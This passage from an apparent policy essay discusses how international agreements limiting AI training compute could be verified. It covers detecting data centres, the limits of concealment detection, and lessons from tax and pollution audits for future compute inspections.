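A site near the limit of what satellites can detect could therefore exceed the European threshold in a month. Some proposed limits are lower. Koopmanschap and Barten list one of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 chips could also reach in a month.

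*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests infrared cameras and electricity monitoring, since chips give off heat and use a lot of power. These methods also work best on large sites. A hundred H100s are hard to spot because they draw about 100 kilowatts, as much as a medium-sized business, and electricity companies have millions of such customers. Even at larger sites, an inspector could mistake a cryptocurrency mine for a data centre.

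The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But the limit assumes that the owner isn't hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately concealed centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they conclude that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes involves installing special hardware in data centres and building another centre that all sides trust. The two conclusions don't necessarily conflict, because inspectors have to find a data centre before they can install anything in it.

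### Do small traders tell us anything about laboratories or states?

We can't use the sizes of the tax effects to predict how much inspections would improve compute declarations, because AI developers differ from the taxpayers studied. The Oslo study excluded the largest tenth of firms, and the Finnish study had no unaudited firms to compare with the largest ones. A restaurant owner may also decide alone what to declare, with only a vague idea of her chance of being caught, but an AI company can draw on lawyers and engineers, and a state can also draw on intelligence services.

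The mechanisms may carry over even where the effect sizes do not, but probably not all equally well. Some depend on mistakes, such as misreading a rule or feeling safe because an audit has just ended, and should matter less for an organization full of experts. Others depend on calculation. Vendors sold hake on days without inspections, companies in Ecuador adjusted a line that nobody could check, and plants in Gujarat hired lenient auditors. A large organization should be able to calculate at least as well as they did. The local governments in the American and Chinese pollution studies seem to have behaved similarly, and Iraq used the buildings that inspectors didn't visit.

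If this is right, findings about how audits fail carry over to compute better than findings about how they succeed. This is an inference from a few cases, and we know about the nuclear and chemical ones only because someone eventually discovered them.

Compute verification has one advantage over wage audits, because the party being inspected may want to prove that its declaration is true. A restaurant owner gains little by proving that her wage declaration is true, but a state may want its rivals to believe that it is holding back so that they will hold back too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists this kind of confidence as one purpose of verification. A developer that wants competitors to join it in a pause also has a reason to make its declaration easy to check.

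Regulators could measure the missing effect sizes through compute inspections. Baker observes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they extended inspections to long-range ones. Regulators could likewise start with companies that already declare their compute, and measure how far the declarations differ from what inspectors find.
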